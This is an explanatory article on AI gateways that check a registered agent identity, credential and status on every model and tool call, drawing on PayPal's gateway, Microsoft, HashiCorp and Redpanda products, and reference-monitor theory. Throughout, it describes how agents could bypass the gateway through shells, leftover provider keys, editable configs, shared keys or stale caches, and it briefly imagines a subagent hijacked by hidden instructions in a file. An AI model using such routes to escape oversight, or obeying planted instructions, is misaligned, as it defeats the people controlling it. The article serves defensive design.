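# AI gateways that require a registered agent identity for every model call and tool call

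## What a gateway is and what it means to require identity on every call

An AI gateway is a server between an organisation's software and the AI models and tools it uses. The gateway checks each request against policy, then forwards or refuses it. Organisations use gateways to control costs, keep API keys in one place and log requests. A gateway can also control AI agents, which are programs that repeatedly call an AI model and carry out the actions specified in its output. If the gateway accepts requests only from agents on the organisation's register, an unregistered agent cannot use models or tools through it.

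### One agent at work

A developer asks a coding agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the software. Bolin (2026) traces this task through Codex CLI, an OpenAI agent that runs on the developer's own machine, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The agent first assembles a prompt from four parts: standing instructions, a list of tools the model can request, the working directory, and the developer's request. It then sends the prompt to the model over the network, which is a model call (or inference call). The model returns a request to run the command that prints the README. The agent runs the command, which is a tool call, appends the file's text to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats, sometimes through hundreds of tool calls, until the model returns a message for the developer without requesting another tool.

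The model only produces text, some of which names a tool and its arguments. The agent program calls the tool, so the model never touches the file. A gateway can therefore sit between the agent program and the model, or between the agent program and the tools.

It is easier to route model calls through a gateway than tool calls. Codex reads the address for its model calls from a configuration file, so an organisation can put its own server's address there. Its tools are more scattered. They include a shell tool that runs commands on the developer's machine, a web search that OpenAI's interface provides, and any tools the user has added through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard by which agents discover and call tools. A gateway for tool calls can handle calls to the MCP tools, but the first step of the README task would bypass it because that command runs locally.

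A gateway on the model calls would see that step twice. The model's request to run the command passes through on its way to the agent, and the output passes through again on the next call, since Codex resends the conversation so far each time. (Some of the model's reasoning travels in encrypted form, which a gateway cannot read.)

For other agents, the tool calls reveal more than the model calls. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) presents a design for an agent that repairs faults on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. When an alert arrives about a payments service, for example, the agent reads the logs through the gateway and proposes a restart, which the gateway holds until an engineer approves it. The agent has no other route to the machines, so every change it makes there passes through the gateway. Its model calls, however, go straight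 to the model provider, subject only to the cloud provider's own access check. The paper gives no measurements, but it shows that an organisation can control an agent's tool calls thoroughly and leave control of its model calls to somebody else.

### Kinds of gateway

The simplest AI gateway for model calls is an LLM proxy, which offers one address and one request format for several model providers. It mainly translates and routes requests, and it need not know which agent is calling. PayPal tried an off-the-shelf proxy before it built its own gateway. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that basic routing worked, but the proxy did not meet the company's needs for real-time traffic, identity-aware authorisation, enforceable budgets or cloud credentials tied to a workload's identity. PayPal's own gateway served more than 12,000 developers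 by September 2026 and handled roughly 200 billion tokens a day, so checking callers at this scale is practical.

A tool gateway is an AI gateway for tool calls. PayPal runs its tool gateway and model gateway as separate platforms. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP gateway as a single endpoint between the agent and the servers that offer tools, and tests seven implementations. Four show the agent the full list of tools, and three give it functions for finding tools as needed. The MCP standard has room for a gateway because it defines how agents list and call tools but leaves authorisation to whoever implements the tool (*Agent-First Tool API*, 2026).

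The tool's own records are a poor substitute for a gateway's. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) points out that a database behind an MCP server authenticates only the server and has no information about the agent that made the request. Adding a tool gateway does not automatically fix this. In the design of *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the gateway authenticates the agent, then authenticates to the tool on the agent's behalf. The tool may still receive only the gateway's identity, in which case only the gateway's log links the action to an agent.

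### Entry, identity, credential, permission

People often use these four words loosely, and an agent can have one without the next. In Google's tutorial *Governing agentic workloads with Agent Gateway on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, engineers deploy a mortgage assistant with an income-verification tool. A bank that built something similar could go wrong at each step.

Suppose the bank's team enters the assistant in the agent registry, which lists each known agent's owner, purpose and status, but runs it under an account that a dozen other programs share. The assistant then has a registry entry but no identity of its own, because other systems can identify only the shared account.

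The team gives the assistant its own name, "mortgage-agent". That name is an identity, but if the assistant only writes it into each request, any other program can do the same. The assistant has no credential, such as a key, token or certificate, to prove that the name is its own. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) finds that most agent frameworks treat identity as a self-declared name or an API key.

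Even after the assistant gets a certificate and proves its identity, the gateway refuses its call to the income-verification tool because nobody has given the assistant permission to use it. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* describes this as the default on its platform, where every connection is blocked until an explicit policy allows it.

NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute, likewise puts identification and authentication under separate headings. It leaves open what an agent's identity should contain, whether it should last longer than one task, and how to issue and revoke agents' keys. Vendors' use of the word "registry" also needs care, because Google Cloud presents its registry mainly as a directory of approved destinations, including agents, tools and servers, while a gateway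 that checks callers needs a registry of callers.

### The rule

The rule under study is that the gateway forwards a call only if the call carries a valid credential for an agent whose registry entry is active.

Both conditions must hold when the call arrives. If the bank retires its mortgage assistant on Monday but its certificate is valid until Friday, the gateway must refuse the assistant's calls on Tuesday. The rule covers both model calls and tool calls. The gateway may still refuse a registered agent that lacks permission or has spent its budget.

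"Active" needs a definition. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) proposes five states: draft, approved, published, deprecated and retired. A draft agent has not yet passed its evaluation, but it must call a model to be evaluated, so an organisation that counts only published agents as active would block its own testing. Letting drafts call test models and test tools is more workable. The paper uses an agent's state mainly to decide whether other agents can discover it. Under the rule, the gateway must also check the state.

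PayPal's gateway comes close to requiring a registered identity for each agent, but it makes an exception for developers, which is where practice tends to fall short. Callers never present a model provider's key. Business applications present a credential that PayPal ties to a registered application, and internal platforms that act for users can get a token only if they are registered and active. Developers use a personal access token that identifies the developer rather than the agent. If one developer runs three agents on that token, the gateway can charge the right person for all three but can't reliably tell them apart, or stop one and leave the others running.

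Governments have begun to ask for much the same. In May 2026 the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published guidance on AI agents. TechInformed reported that it calls for each agent to be built as a distinct cryptographic principal with its own keys or certificates, and for operators to keep a trusted registry. The guidance also calls for refusing any agent or key not in the registry. On the commercial side, *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (Mitchell, 2026) lists Google's agent identity, registry and gateway among the functions that became generally available in July 2026.

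If the rule holds, an organisation gets an inventory that includes every agent in use. A survey of agents goes out of date as soon as someone starts a new one, but under this rule an unregistered agent gets no answer from any model, so its owner has to register it before it can do any work. The inventory can still list agents that nobody runs any more. The organisation can also trace each call to the person who authorised it. Sasidharan and colleagues list among the failures of direct integration that keys spread across applications, with no reliable way to make that link.

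The last is a way to stop an agent. Podala Narasimha argues that if an agent can act only through mediated paths, revoking its identity stops it even if its process keeps running. The argument is sound, but it depends on the agent having no unmediated path.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

Computer security has had a theory of such checkpoints for half a century. Anderson wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The danger was that a user who was allowed to log in could write a program to reach data beyond their clearance. An agent that works inside a company's network poses a similar problem.

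Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to reach data, another program or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might reach, and the allowed operations in the cells. For a gateway, the rows are agents and the columns are models and tools.

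Anderson required three things of any such mechanism:

- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

The study applied these tests to GCOS III, an operating system of the day, and it failed all of them. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, however, a program had to go through the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the system did not always invoke the check. The supervisor could not qualify as the monitor itself because, with its supporting software, it ran to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The system also failed the test for tampering, since several teams had already broken in.

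A gateway can fail the same tests. For example, a coding agent may send all its MCP calls through a tool gateway but also have an unrestricted shell and a model provider's key on the same machine. Even if the gateway checks every call it receives correctly, the agent can do its important work through the shell or by calling the provider directly. Zou and colleagues, who apply the reference monitor to agents, therefore make it a condition of soundness that the agent has no other access to the same models, tools or data stores, whether through leftover credentials or direct connections. PayPal partly meets this condition through credential brokering, in which the gateway holds or fetches the provider's credentials and the caller never receives them.

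Codex reads its model address from a configuration file in the user's home directory. Setting that address is a convenient way to route cooperative traffic through a gateway, but it isn't tamper-proof. The user can edit the file, and perhaps the agent can too, so the setting cannot force calls to go through the gateway.

Gateways do worst on the requirement to be small enough to verify. PayPal's gateway translates between vendors' formats, counts tokens, applies budgets and, for some uses, screens prompts for personal data. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the trusted part of their own system is not small. The identity check could be small, since it only has to verify a credential and look up a status, and PayPal does run authentication and policy decisions in a separate service from translation. But the proxy that must consult that service on each call must also be trusted. Complete verification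 in Anderson's sense looks out of reach for gateways of this kind, so testing has to provide some of the missing assurance.

The reference monitor depends on the system having already identified every user, and Anderson deliberately treated identification as a separate problem. That problem is still open for agents, and registries and credentials are meant to solve it.

Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned "always invoked" into a general design principle, complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object for authority. They drew consequences that bear directly on a gateway. The system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. The principle holds during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal running, so a gateway that waves calls through when its policy service is down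 breaks it. (PayPal's rejects them.)

They were also wary of any design that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may since have changed. PayPal's tokens for internal platforms illustrate the risk. The issuing service confirms that the platform is active, but the gateway later verifies the token without contacting that service. If PayPal deactivates a platform after issuing its token, the platform keeps its access until the token expires, unless the gateway gets the update some other way.

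### Two measures of coverage

Few organisations will achieve complete mediation, so it helps to measure coverage, the share of agent activity that passes through the gateway. An organisation can measure it by agents or by calls. Coverage by agents is the number of registered agents that use the gateway, divided by the number of agents the organisation has running. Coverage by calls is the number of calls that pass through the gateway, divided by all the calls those agents make.

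Coverage by agents and coverage by calls can differ widely. Say an organisation has 100 agents that together make 10,000 calls a day. If 95 of them are registered and use the gateway, but the five unregistered agents make 4,000 of the calls, the gateway covers 95% of agents but only 60% of calls. Each unregistered agent makes 800 calls a day, against about 63 for each registered one. That pattern is plausible if the unregistered agents are heavily used systems that predate the gateway and that nobody wants to interrupt.

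Registered agents can also bypass the gateway. If the 95 registered agents send a tenth of their 6,000 calls by another route, coverage by calls falls to 54%, while coverage by agents stays at 95%. High coverage by calls can also hide a serious risk. If the five unregistered agents make only 1% of the calls, coverage by calls is 99%, even if one of those agents can move money. Model calls and tool calls need separate counts, because an agent may send all of one kind through a gateway and none of the other. An agent that uses a self-hosted model, which runs on hardware its user owns or rents, may make model calls that no provider bills.

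The gateway's own log cannot provide either figure. Every call the gateway forwarded came from a registered agent, so coverage calculated from the log alone is always 100%. Any trace of the other 4,000 calls would be in providers' invoices and network records.

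## Registering an agent and giving it a credential

A team has to register its legitimate agents before a gateway can refuse unregistered ones. For each agent, the team creates an entry, names an owner, decides what the identity belongs to, issues a credential and sets the credential's lifetime. It eventually retires the agent. Most of the hard decisions are about what the identity belongs to and which credential proves it.

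### Creating the entry and naming an owner

An organisation should first decide who may create entries. The Model Context Protocol has relied on dynamic client registration, in which any program can ask a server for a client ID, which identifies the program in OAuth, the usual standard for delegated access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that open registration creates anonymous clients with no link to an accountable developer or organisation. If a gateway accepted such clients, an unregistered agent could register itself just before its first call. Only signed-in staff, or a deployment system acting for them, should therefore be able to create entries.

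The fields below are the ones worth having. Some feed the gateway's decision, and others only help people afterwards.

| Field | Use when a call arrives |
|---|---|
| Agent ID, never reused | Matches the credential to the entry; goes into the log |
| Linked identity or key | Lets the gateway find the entry from the credential |
| Status | The gateway refuses the call unless the entry is active |
| Owner | Plays no part in the decision; tells staff whom to call |
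| Purpose | Plays no part in the decision; reviewers compare it with the agent's behaviour |
| Permitted models and tools | The gateway refuses anything outside the list |
| Limit when acting for a person | Caps what the agent can do with that person's rights |
| Environment | Keeps a test agent on test models and test tools |
| Approved model, prompt version and tool list | Shows whether the agent has changed since approval |
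| Right to start subagents | Decides whether a subagent can get a token |
| Review date | Lets the gateway treat an unreviewed agent as suspended |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes also recording the agent's memory stores, the sources it retrieves documents from, and the point at which a human must approve an action. Commercial registries hold less. In Vault, HashiCorp's software for managing secrets, an agent's record has an ID, a name, a linked identity, an owner, a description and a set of limiting policies (*Agent registry*). Agent 365, Microsoft's agent inventory, records much the same, along with where the agent came from. Neither record has a status field, so a gateway using either would have to read the agent's status from the identity system.

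Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent between a sponsor, who is accountable for its purpose, and an owner, who handles its technical upkeep. Either can disable the agent's identity, but only an owner can re-enable it. Microsoft also recommends that sponsors confirm every 6 to 12 months that each agent is still needed. An entry that names someone who has left won't help during an incident, and Microsoft now offers a workflow that transfers sponsorship when a sponsor leaves or changes roles.

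### One agent and its 50 subagents

Suppose the bank from the earlier example builds a file-review agent that takes loan files in batches of 50 and starts a subagent for each file. The bank deploys the same design twice, once for home loans and once for business loans. Each deployment runs as two copies, and each copy processes five batches a day, one at a time. That makes 20 batches and 1,000 subagents a day, with up to 200 subagents running at once.

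If a bank's subagent reads a file with hidden instructions and starts requesting credit reports on strangers, how much the bank can find out and stop depends on what it registered.

| Identity belongs to | The log can name | Revoking it stops, at most | Registrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | "File review" | 4 copies and 200 subagents | 1 |
| Deployment | Home loans or business loans | 2 copies and 100 subagents | 2 |
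| Running instance | One copy | 1 copy and 50 subagents | 4, plus one at each restart |
| Session | One batch | 1 batch of 50 subagents | 20 a day |
| Subagent | The subagent on one file | 1 subagent | 1,000 a day, plus the parent agents |

Revoking a session leaves that copy free to start its next batch, while revoking the instance does not.

In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, an "agent identity blueprint" corresponds to the design and an "agent identity" roughly to a deployment. Microsoft's example is a sales assistant with one blueprint and separate identities for the North American and South American sales teams. When several agents with different jobs share a deployment, Microsoft gives each role its own identity, but it advises against separate identities for replicas, sessions or individual documents. Microsoft's best-practice page calls for a unique identity per agent instance,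 which is consistent with its advice on replicas only if "instance" means a deployment and not a running copy.

Microsoft supports temporary identities that a coordinating agent creates at runtime and deletes afterwards. Creating each one adds an unpredictable delay, and the bank would need 50 per batch. Microsoft also limits other companies' platforms to 250 identities per blueprint if they use application-only permissions. A fifth copy of the file-review agent would bring the number of subagents alone to 250.

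It takes less work to register only two roles in each deployment, the parent and the subagent, for four entries in all. A token service then adds a session number and a subagent number to each short-lived token. The gateway can log these numbers and block one subagent without affecting the other 49. The token service must add the numbers because the gateway can't verify a number that an agent writes into its own request. If all 50 subagents run in one process, a compromised subagent may be able to read the others' tokens, so the numbers are better for tracing faults than for containing an attacker.

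### Credentials and what a thief can do with them

The simplest credential is a shared API key. An administrator generates a long random string and pastes it into every agent's settings. Each agent sends the key with every call, and the gateway checks only that it is correct. Anyone who steals the key can use it from any machine that can reach the gateway, with the combined rights of all the agents that hold it. The log doesn't help find the thief, and replacing the key interrupts every agent at once.

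A gateway can instead issue each agent its own virtual key, which works only at the gateway. The gateway stores a hash of the key with the agent's entry. When a call arrives, the gateway hashes the key, finds the matching entry and checks the agent's status, then uses credential brokering to reach the model provider. Someone who steals the key can pose as that agent and spend its budget, but cannot use it to call the provider directly. Revoking the key affects only that agent.

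To get a signed token, the agent first proves its identity to a token service. The service returns the token, a short signed document that names the agent, the server the token is for and an expiry time. The agent attaches the token to its calls, and the gateway checks the signature, the intended server and the expiry time, then looks up the agent's status. A stolen token works only at the named server, and only until it expires or the bank revokes the agent.

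The agent still needs a credential to get its first token. Redpanda's *Set Up a Self-Managed Agent* describes a commercial gateway where the agent exchanges a client ID and a client secret for a short-lived token. A thief who copies the secret can keep requesting new tokens for as long as the secret is valid, so the short life of each token gives little protection.

SPIFFE, an open standard for naming running software, removes the need for a stored secret. A service on the agent's machine checks details of the program, such as the container and account it runs under, against rules that administrators have set. If they match, the program receives a short-lived certificate. It then connects to the gateway over mutual TLS, in which each side presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. A thief needs both the certificate and the private key to pose as the agent, and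 can do so only until the certificate expires. An attacker who controls the agent's machine can make calls from there without stealing either.

SPIFFE works best on infrastructure that the organisation controls. South points out that an outside company can't see that infrastructure, so it can't check the evidence behind the certificate. SPIFFE also identifies a workload, usually a process or container, so 50 subagents in one process would share a certificate.

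DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", binds a token to a key without certificates. The agent generates a key pair and sends the public key when it requests a token, and the service puts a fingerprint of that key into the token. For every call, the agent signs a new proof containing the time, a unique number, the request's address and method, and a hash of the token. The gateway checks that the proof is recent and that its key matches the fingerprint. A thief with only the token cannot produce a proof, but one who captures a token and a proof together may be able to reuse them for a short time if the gateway doesn't record which proofs have been used. The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so the thief could reuse it to send a different prompt to the same model address.

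Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a small access broker in Python and attacked it. The broker ties each token to the workload that received it and narrows the token's permissions whenever one agent delegates to another. It resisted 11 designed attacks and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. But a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity, so the security of a bound token depends on how well the organisation protects that identity.

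They also simulated a compromised subagent in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. If the parent passed on its own unrestricted token, the subagent could reach all 8,100. With a narrowed token, it could reach an average of 1.5. The contrast follows almost directly from the setup, and the researchers work for a company that sells this kind of product, but the simulation does show how much a subagent can reach when a parent shares its credential. In the bank's case, binding the token would not have helped, because the subagent on the bad file was using its own valid credential, but limiting that token to the credit record of the applicant in the file would have.

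Virtual keys are a reasonable start for an organisation that now uses one shared key. SPIFFE certificates or DPoP are justified for agents that can move money or change customer records.

### Setting a lifetime and retiring the agent

Redpanda's client secrets expire after 90 days by default, but an administrator can choose any longer period. For production, Microsoft recommends either certificates that are rotated at least once a year or managed identities, which don't require storing a secret.

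Because the gateway also checks status on every call, short lifetimes mainly limit the damage from thefts that nobody notices. Even a five-minute credential would allow 3,000 calls at ten calls a second. South therefore suggests credentials that permit a fixed number of operations. A gateway could enforce such a limit because every call already passes through it.

South wants an organisation retiring an agent to delete its identity permanently and notify every connected system, because a revoked identity that keeps its registration and trust relationships could come back into use. Surapani and colleagues instead keep a "retired" state, separate from "suspended", so that audit records survive. An organisation can meet most of both aims by deleting the agent's credentials and permissions, keeping its registry entry and never reusing its ID. A later section covers cutting off an agent in an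 emergency.

### Naming the agent and the person it acts for

The bank's mortgage assistant sometimes works for a loan officer, say Ana. If it uses Ana's login, its calls look like hers. South describes this practice as common and says the resulting logs cannot be used to distinguish what a person did from what an agent did for them.

A delegation token identifies both the user and the agent. When Ana, an employee, signs in, the assistant sends the token from her session to the token service together with its own credential. The service checks that Ana may use the assistant and has agreed to let it act for her, then issues a new token whose subject field (`sub`) identifies Ana and whose actor field (`act`) identifies the assistant. The gateway looks up the actor in the agent registry and the subject in the staff directory. A gateway that read only the subject would find a valid employee and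 might never check whether the agent was registered.

When an agent works alone, as the file-review agent does, Microsoft makes the agent itself the subject of the token because there is no person to name. An agent that works both alone and on a person's behalf needs both kinds of token.

When an agent acts on someone's behalf, HashiCorp's Vault allows only the actions that both of them are permitted to take. If Ana can read and approve loans but the assistant's limit covers only reading, the assistant can only read loans for her. If an agent has no such limit on record, Vault rejects every request the agent makes on someone's behalf.

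A subagent adds a link to the chain, and South argues that the service at the end should be able to verify every link back to the person. The parent can request a narrower token from the token service each time, which adds a network trip but keeps revocation simple. Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let the parent narrow a token itself, but the copies it passes on are then hard to revoke. Requesting each narrower token from the token service seems the better fit for an organisation that already runs a central gateway.

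None of this records what Ana asked for. An ordinary OAuth permission such as "send email" doesn't specify the recipient or the task, as Surapani and colleagues note.

### Being on the list without passing the gate

Microsoft lists an organisation's agents in Agent 365 but manages their identities, where they have them, in Entra. Semperis, a security company, tested the link between the two by registering an agent in Agent 365 without supplying an identity. Microsoft's service created the record anyway, without linking it to an identity. Microsoft calls these "registry-only agents" and says they may still be going through onboarding or may use another company's identity system.

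An unlinked entry is useful for an inventory, but it gives a gateway nothing to match a credential against, so the gateway would refuse that agent's calls. More likely, the agent never calls the gateway, because it reaches its models and tools by another route and keeps working while it appears on the list. The reverse mismatch is also possible, since Microsoft warns that some existing blueprints may not appear in the inventory. An organisation on this platform should regularly compare the two lists.

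HashiCorp Vault requires every new agent record to be linked to an existing identity. But an identity can exist without an agent record, and Vault then treats it as an ordinary program. An agent that signs in with such an identity isn't subject to the rules for agents, so a gateway has to require an agent record as well as a valid identity.

Redpanda combines agent registration with its gateway. A team can keep running an agent on its own machines, in any framework, and register it with Redpanda as an identity. The form won't create the agent until the team has chosen what the agent may call. Redpanda then sets up an account for the agent, and the team generates a secret, which the system displays once. After that, the team changes the addresses in the agent's code so that model calls and MCP tool calls both go to Redpanda's gateway, using the same credential.

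Of these three products, Redpanda's comes closest to requiring a registered identity for every model call and tool call, because agents use that identity to call models. But the entry holds no model, prompt or tool configuration, and the form has no separate field for an owner. An agent that kept an old provider key could also bypass the gateway.

### The state of standards

South judged in October 2025 that existing standards work when one organisation controls the agent, the tools and the login system, but fall short when agents cross between organisations or delegate to each other. A gateway inside a company mostly meets the first condition. South also considered a client ID alone too weak to identify an agent. Companies use the SCIM protocol to create and remove staff accounts, and South described an experimental extension that would handle agents in the same way.

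The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, has taken up parts of the problem. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people from companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, proposes best practices for applying existing standards without defining new protocols. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has adopted the document, and the working-group version that replaced it in September 2026 is still a draft. The OAuth group held a series of meetings that month on whether OAuth's older assumptions suit agents. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) cautions that discussing a proposal in the group doesn't make it a standard.

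At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups touched on what a client ID identifies. It may be a piece of software or one running copy of it, and the standards have not always been clear which. Another session, called AUDIT, dealt with tracing delegation by agents. The IETF had declined Kühlewind's request for a session of that name in July, so this work is at an early stage.

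Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why a service wants to identify an agent. Assigning blame for a bad purchase requires different information from blocking malicious traffic, and some purposes may not need an identity at all. Flanagan is partly concerned with privacy, which a later section covers. A gateway needs an identity that points to one registry entry and that it can refuse without stopping unrelated work. This favours identifying the deployment, or a role within it, over identifying the agent's design.

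### When the model or prompt changes

Suppose the bank approves its mortgage assistant in March to explain loan terms. In June a developer switches it to a cheaper model and rewrites its prompt so that it also recommends loans. The entry is still active and the certificate is still valid. All five credentials would still work, because they identify the program or whoever holds the key, and neither has changed.

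Surapani and colleagues treat a change to an agent's prompt or model as a reason to revoke its credentials. They would require fresh approval when the agent gains a tool or when a tool's description changes, since a new description can let the agent do something new without any change to its own code.

A gateway that handles model calls can detect some of this by comparing the model name in each request with the entry. The standing instructions are usually sent with each call too, so the gateway can check their hash against that of the approved version. Developers would have to keep dates and other variable text out of the hashed part. These checks can still miss changes, because a developer can put new instructions elsewhere in the request, and a provider can update a model without changing its name.

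Teams may change prompts daily, and Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy procedures push people towards unregistered agents, so requiring approval for every edit would be a mistake. It is better to keep the agent's identity the same and give each approved configuration a version number. A small wording change creates a new version automatically, while a new tool, a new purpose or a different model suspends the agent until somebody approves it. The version number in the log shows which calls came before the change.

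### When two agents share a key

Suppose a developer copies the mortgage assistant's virtual key into a second agent that chases late payments. Nobody has registered the second agent, but its calls carry a valid credential for an active entry, so the gateway forwards them and logs them under the mortgage assistant. The bank will miss the second agent if it counts its agents from the registry, and revoking the key will stop both agents.

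The gateway may be able to detect that two agents share a key if calls made with it suddenly contain two different sets of standing instructions, or if its spending doubles. Calls from two machines are weak evidence of sharing, because replicas of one agent produce the same pattern. SPIFFE makes accidental sharing harder, since the second agent would have to match the rules for the first agent's identity. But if both agents run under the same account and the rules check only the account, both will get the same identity. DPoP stops someone who copies only the token, but not a developer who also copies the private key.

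Entra's design includes a form of key sharing, because individual agent identities have no credentials of their own and their blueprint holds the credentials for all of them. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that whoever controls a blueprint can act as any identity under it, even in other companies' systems if the blueprint's publisher has shared it with them. So even if the file-review agent and the mortgage assistant had separate names, permissions and log entries, a program with their shared blueprint's credential could act as either. Microsoft advises using one blueprint per trust boundary, meaning a group of agents that would all be compromised if one were. Agents that the bank needs to tell apart after a break-in should have separate blueprints, with credentials stored where the other agents can't read them.

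## Checking identity on model calls

The gateway has to check an agent's credential on every model call without slowing the agent down much. Sasidharan and colleagues describe each step of such a check in PayPal's Cosmos LLM Gateway, which handles millions of requests a day for developers and hundreds of business uses, across more than 100 models. PayPal's gateway identifies people and applications rather than agents, but a gateway for registered agents would need most of the same steps.

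### The path of one call

Suppose Ravi, a PayPal developer, runs a coding agent that requests a Claude model. The agent sends the request to the gateway with Ravi's personal access token. PayPal built the gateway on Envoy, an open-source proxy, and Envoy passes the request to a control service that decides whether to allow it. Envoy has to hold the whole request while it waits, because the model's name is in the body, not the address.

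The control service first authenticates the caller. It accepts only PayPal's own credentials, so it rejects any request with no credential, an invalid one or a model provider's key.

Next, the control service looks up the model in PayPal's registry, which lists models, providers and prices, not agents. If the model isn't on the list, the gateway returns a "not found" error (HTTP 404). It returns the same error if the model exists but Ravi isn't allowed to use it, so that nobody can discover a restricted model by guessing its name. The real reason goes into the logs, where operators can read it.

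Access depends on Ravi's position in the company. A rule can bar everyone who reports to a particular executive, directly or through other managers, and the gateway checks it against Ravi's reporting chain. If Ravi's team moves, its access changes without anyone editing the rule. A business unit can also switch off a model for its own staff, but can't switch on one that the company has locked.

For uses that involve sensitive data, the gateway also searches the prompt for personal and payment details. Depending on the policy, it refuses the request, masks the details, or replaces them with realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the reply.

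The gateway obtains a credential for the model provider only after the access rules allow the call, and it never passes that credential to Ravi's agent. Depending on the provider and the caller, the gateway may use a credential for Ravi, a short-lived one for the calling application, or its own cloud identity.

The control service then checks rate limits and spending. PayPal keeps a running total in dollars for each person and each model, and compares the totals with that person's limits. If Ravi has used up a monthly allowance for Anthropic's largest models, the gateway blocks further calls to those models but still forwards calls to others. This also limits what Ravi's agent can spend if it gets stuck in a loop. The agent can go slightly over the limit, because the gateway prices a call only after the reply ends. The call that crosses the limit goes through, and so would any others that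 the agent had already started in parallel.

A filter inside Envoy now translates the request into the provider's format, without making any decision about the caller. The provider streams its reply in small pieces, sometimes thousands of them, and the filter translates each one without going back to the control service. PayPal chose this split to keep the identity and policy checks from delaying the stream, so all the checks happen before the reply begins.

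When the reply ends, the control service calculates the cost and adds it to Ravi's total. Envoy writes a usage record with the caller, the model, the token counts, the cost and the outcome. PayPal's first version sent these records through an in-memory queue and lost some whenever the queue filled up or a client disconnected early. The current version also records interrupted replies and refused requests. The refusals are useful because a run of failed authentications may be the first sign of an unregistered agent.

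PayPal also had to decide which failures should block traffic. The gateway rejects a call if the control service is down, or if it can't evaluate an access rule or finish a required search for sensitive data. An error in a spending rule blocks the call only if PayPal is enforcing spending rules rather than trialling them. A failure in the metrics service doesn't block calls. If a policy update fails to load, the gateway keeps using the last good version, so traffic continues but a new ban has no effect yet. Administrators can see the saved and enforced versions separately, so after barring a model they can check that the two match.

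### What the check costs in time

PayPal measured the delay with a stand-in for the model provider that always took 110 milliseconds to answer. In the test closest to a busy day, two gateway instances, with four virtual processors each, handled about 2,260 requests a second for five minutes. The gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 11 milliseconds, and no requests failed. Halving the load did not change these figures, which suggests that requests were not queueing.

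This delay affects agents more than people because agents make many calls in sequence. An agent that makes 300 calls would lose 1.2 seconds at the median delay, or 3.3 seconds if every call hit the 99th percentile, which is very unlikely. If the model takes five seconds to answer each call, the whole job takes 25 minutes, and the gateway adds about 0.1% to 0.2%.

The real delay is probably longer. All the simulated users shared one credential, so the control service could authenticate them from its memory instead of checking thousands of different callers. The test also left out translating replies, and Sasidharan and colleagues note that the delay depends on the policies and features each workload uses. But even at ten times the median, or 40 milliseconds a call, the agent would lose 12 seconds on its 25-minute job, so delay is a weak reason to exempt agents from the check.

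The shared credential leaves open the more important question of how much overhead it adds to look up an agent's current status on every call. PayPal's benchmark doesn't measure this. Under the rule, the gateway must confirm on each call that the agent's registry entry is still active. If it cached the answer for 60 seconds, a revoked agent could keep working for up to a minute and, at ten calls a second, make up to 600 more calls.

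### People and applications, not agents

PayPal's usage record identifies Ravi as the caller when the coding agent makes a call, and the application when a business application does. A company could approximate a registered agent identity by registering each business agent as a separate application.

When Ravi signs in to an internal platform that runs agents for staff, PayPal's token service issues a token that names both Ravi and the platform. Ravi is the subject of the token, and the platform is only a label on the usage record. PayPal charges the spending to Ravi and applies Ravi's access rules. The platform can add further labels, such as a workflow name, but these never widen what the caller may do. If the platform runs 20 agents for Ravi, the gateway applies the same access rules to all of them.

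The workflow budget comes closest to limiting a single agent. The token service can write a spending cap into the token, and the gateway applies that cap to the workflow's total spending across all its users. If a workflow contains only one agent, the cap limits that agent without affecting Ravi's other work. However, the cap only limits spending, and an agent can do a lot of damage while spending little.

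PayPal's reporting-chain rules and personal budgets apply only to calls that it attributes to a person. It governs other calls through the application's registration. A business agent registered as an application therefore has its own identity but isn't subject to the personal limits. A company that copied this design would also need to set limits for each registered agent.

Sasidharan and colleagues report that work is under way to extend the gateway to MCP tool calls and autonomous agents, with identity, policy and audit on every action. The model gateway already records which tool calls the model generates. PayPal uses this data to find tools that a developer's software keeps offering to the model but the model never uses. The same data could show that a documentation agent's model had generated a call to a payment tool, but not whether the agent carried it out.

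### When one call lasts 30 minutes

PayPal also sends voice support through the gateway, with more than 2,000 conversations at once. Each conversation uses a single connection, which can stay open for 30 minutes while the gateway forwards audio in both directions as it arrives. The paper describes no repeated identity check during the conversation. If the gateway checks identity only when the connection opens, "every call" means every conversation, and an agent that loses its registration after two minutes could keep talking to the customer for another 28.

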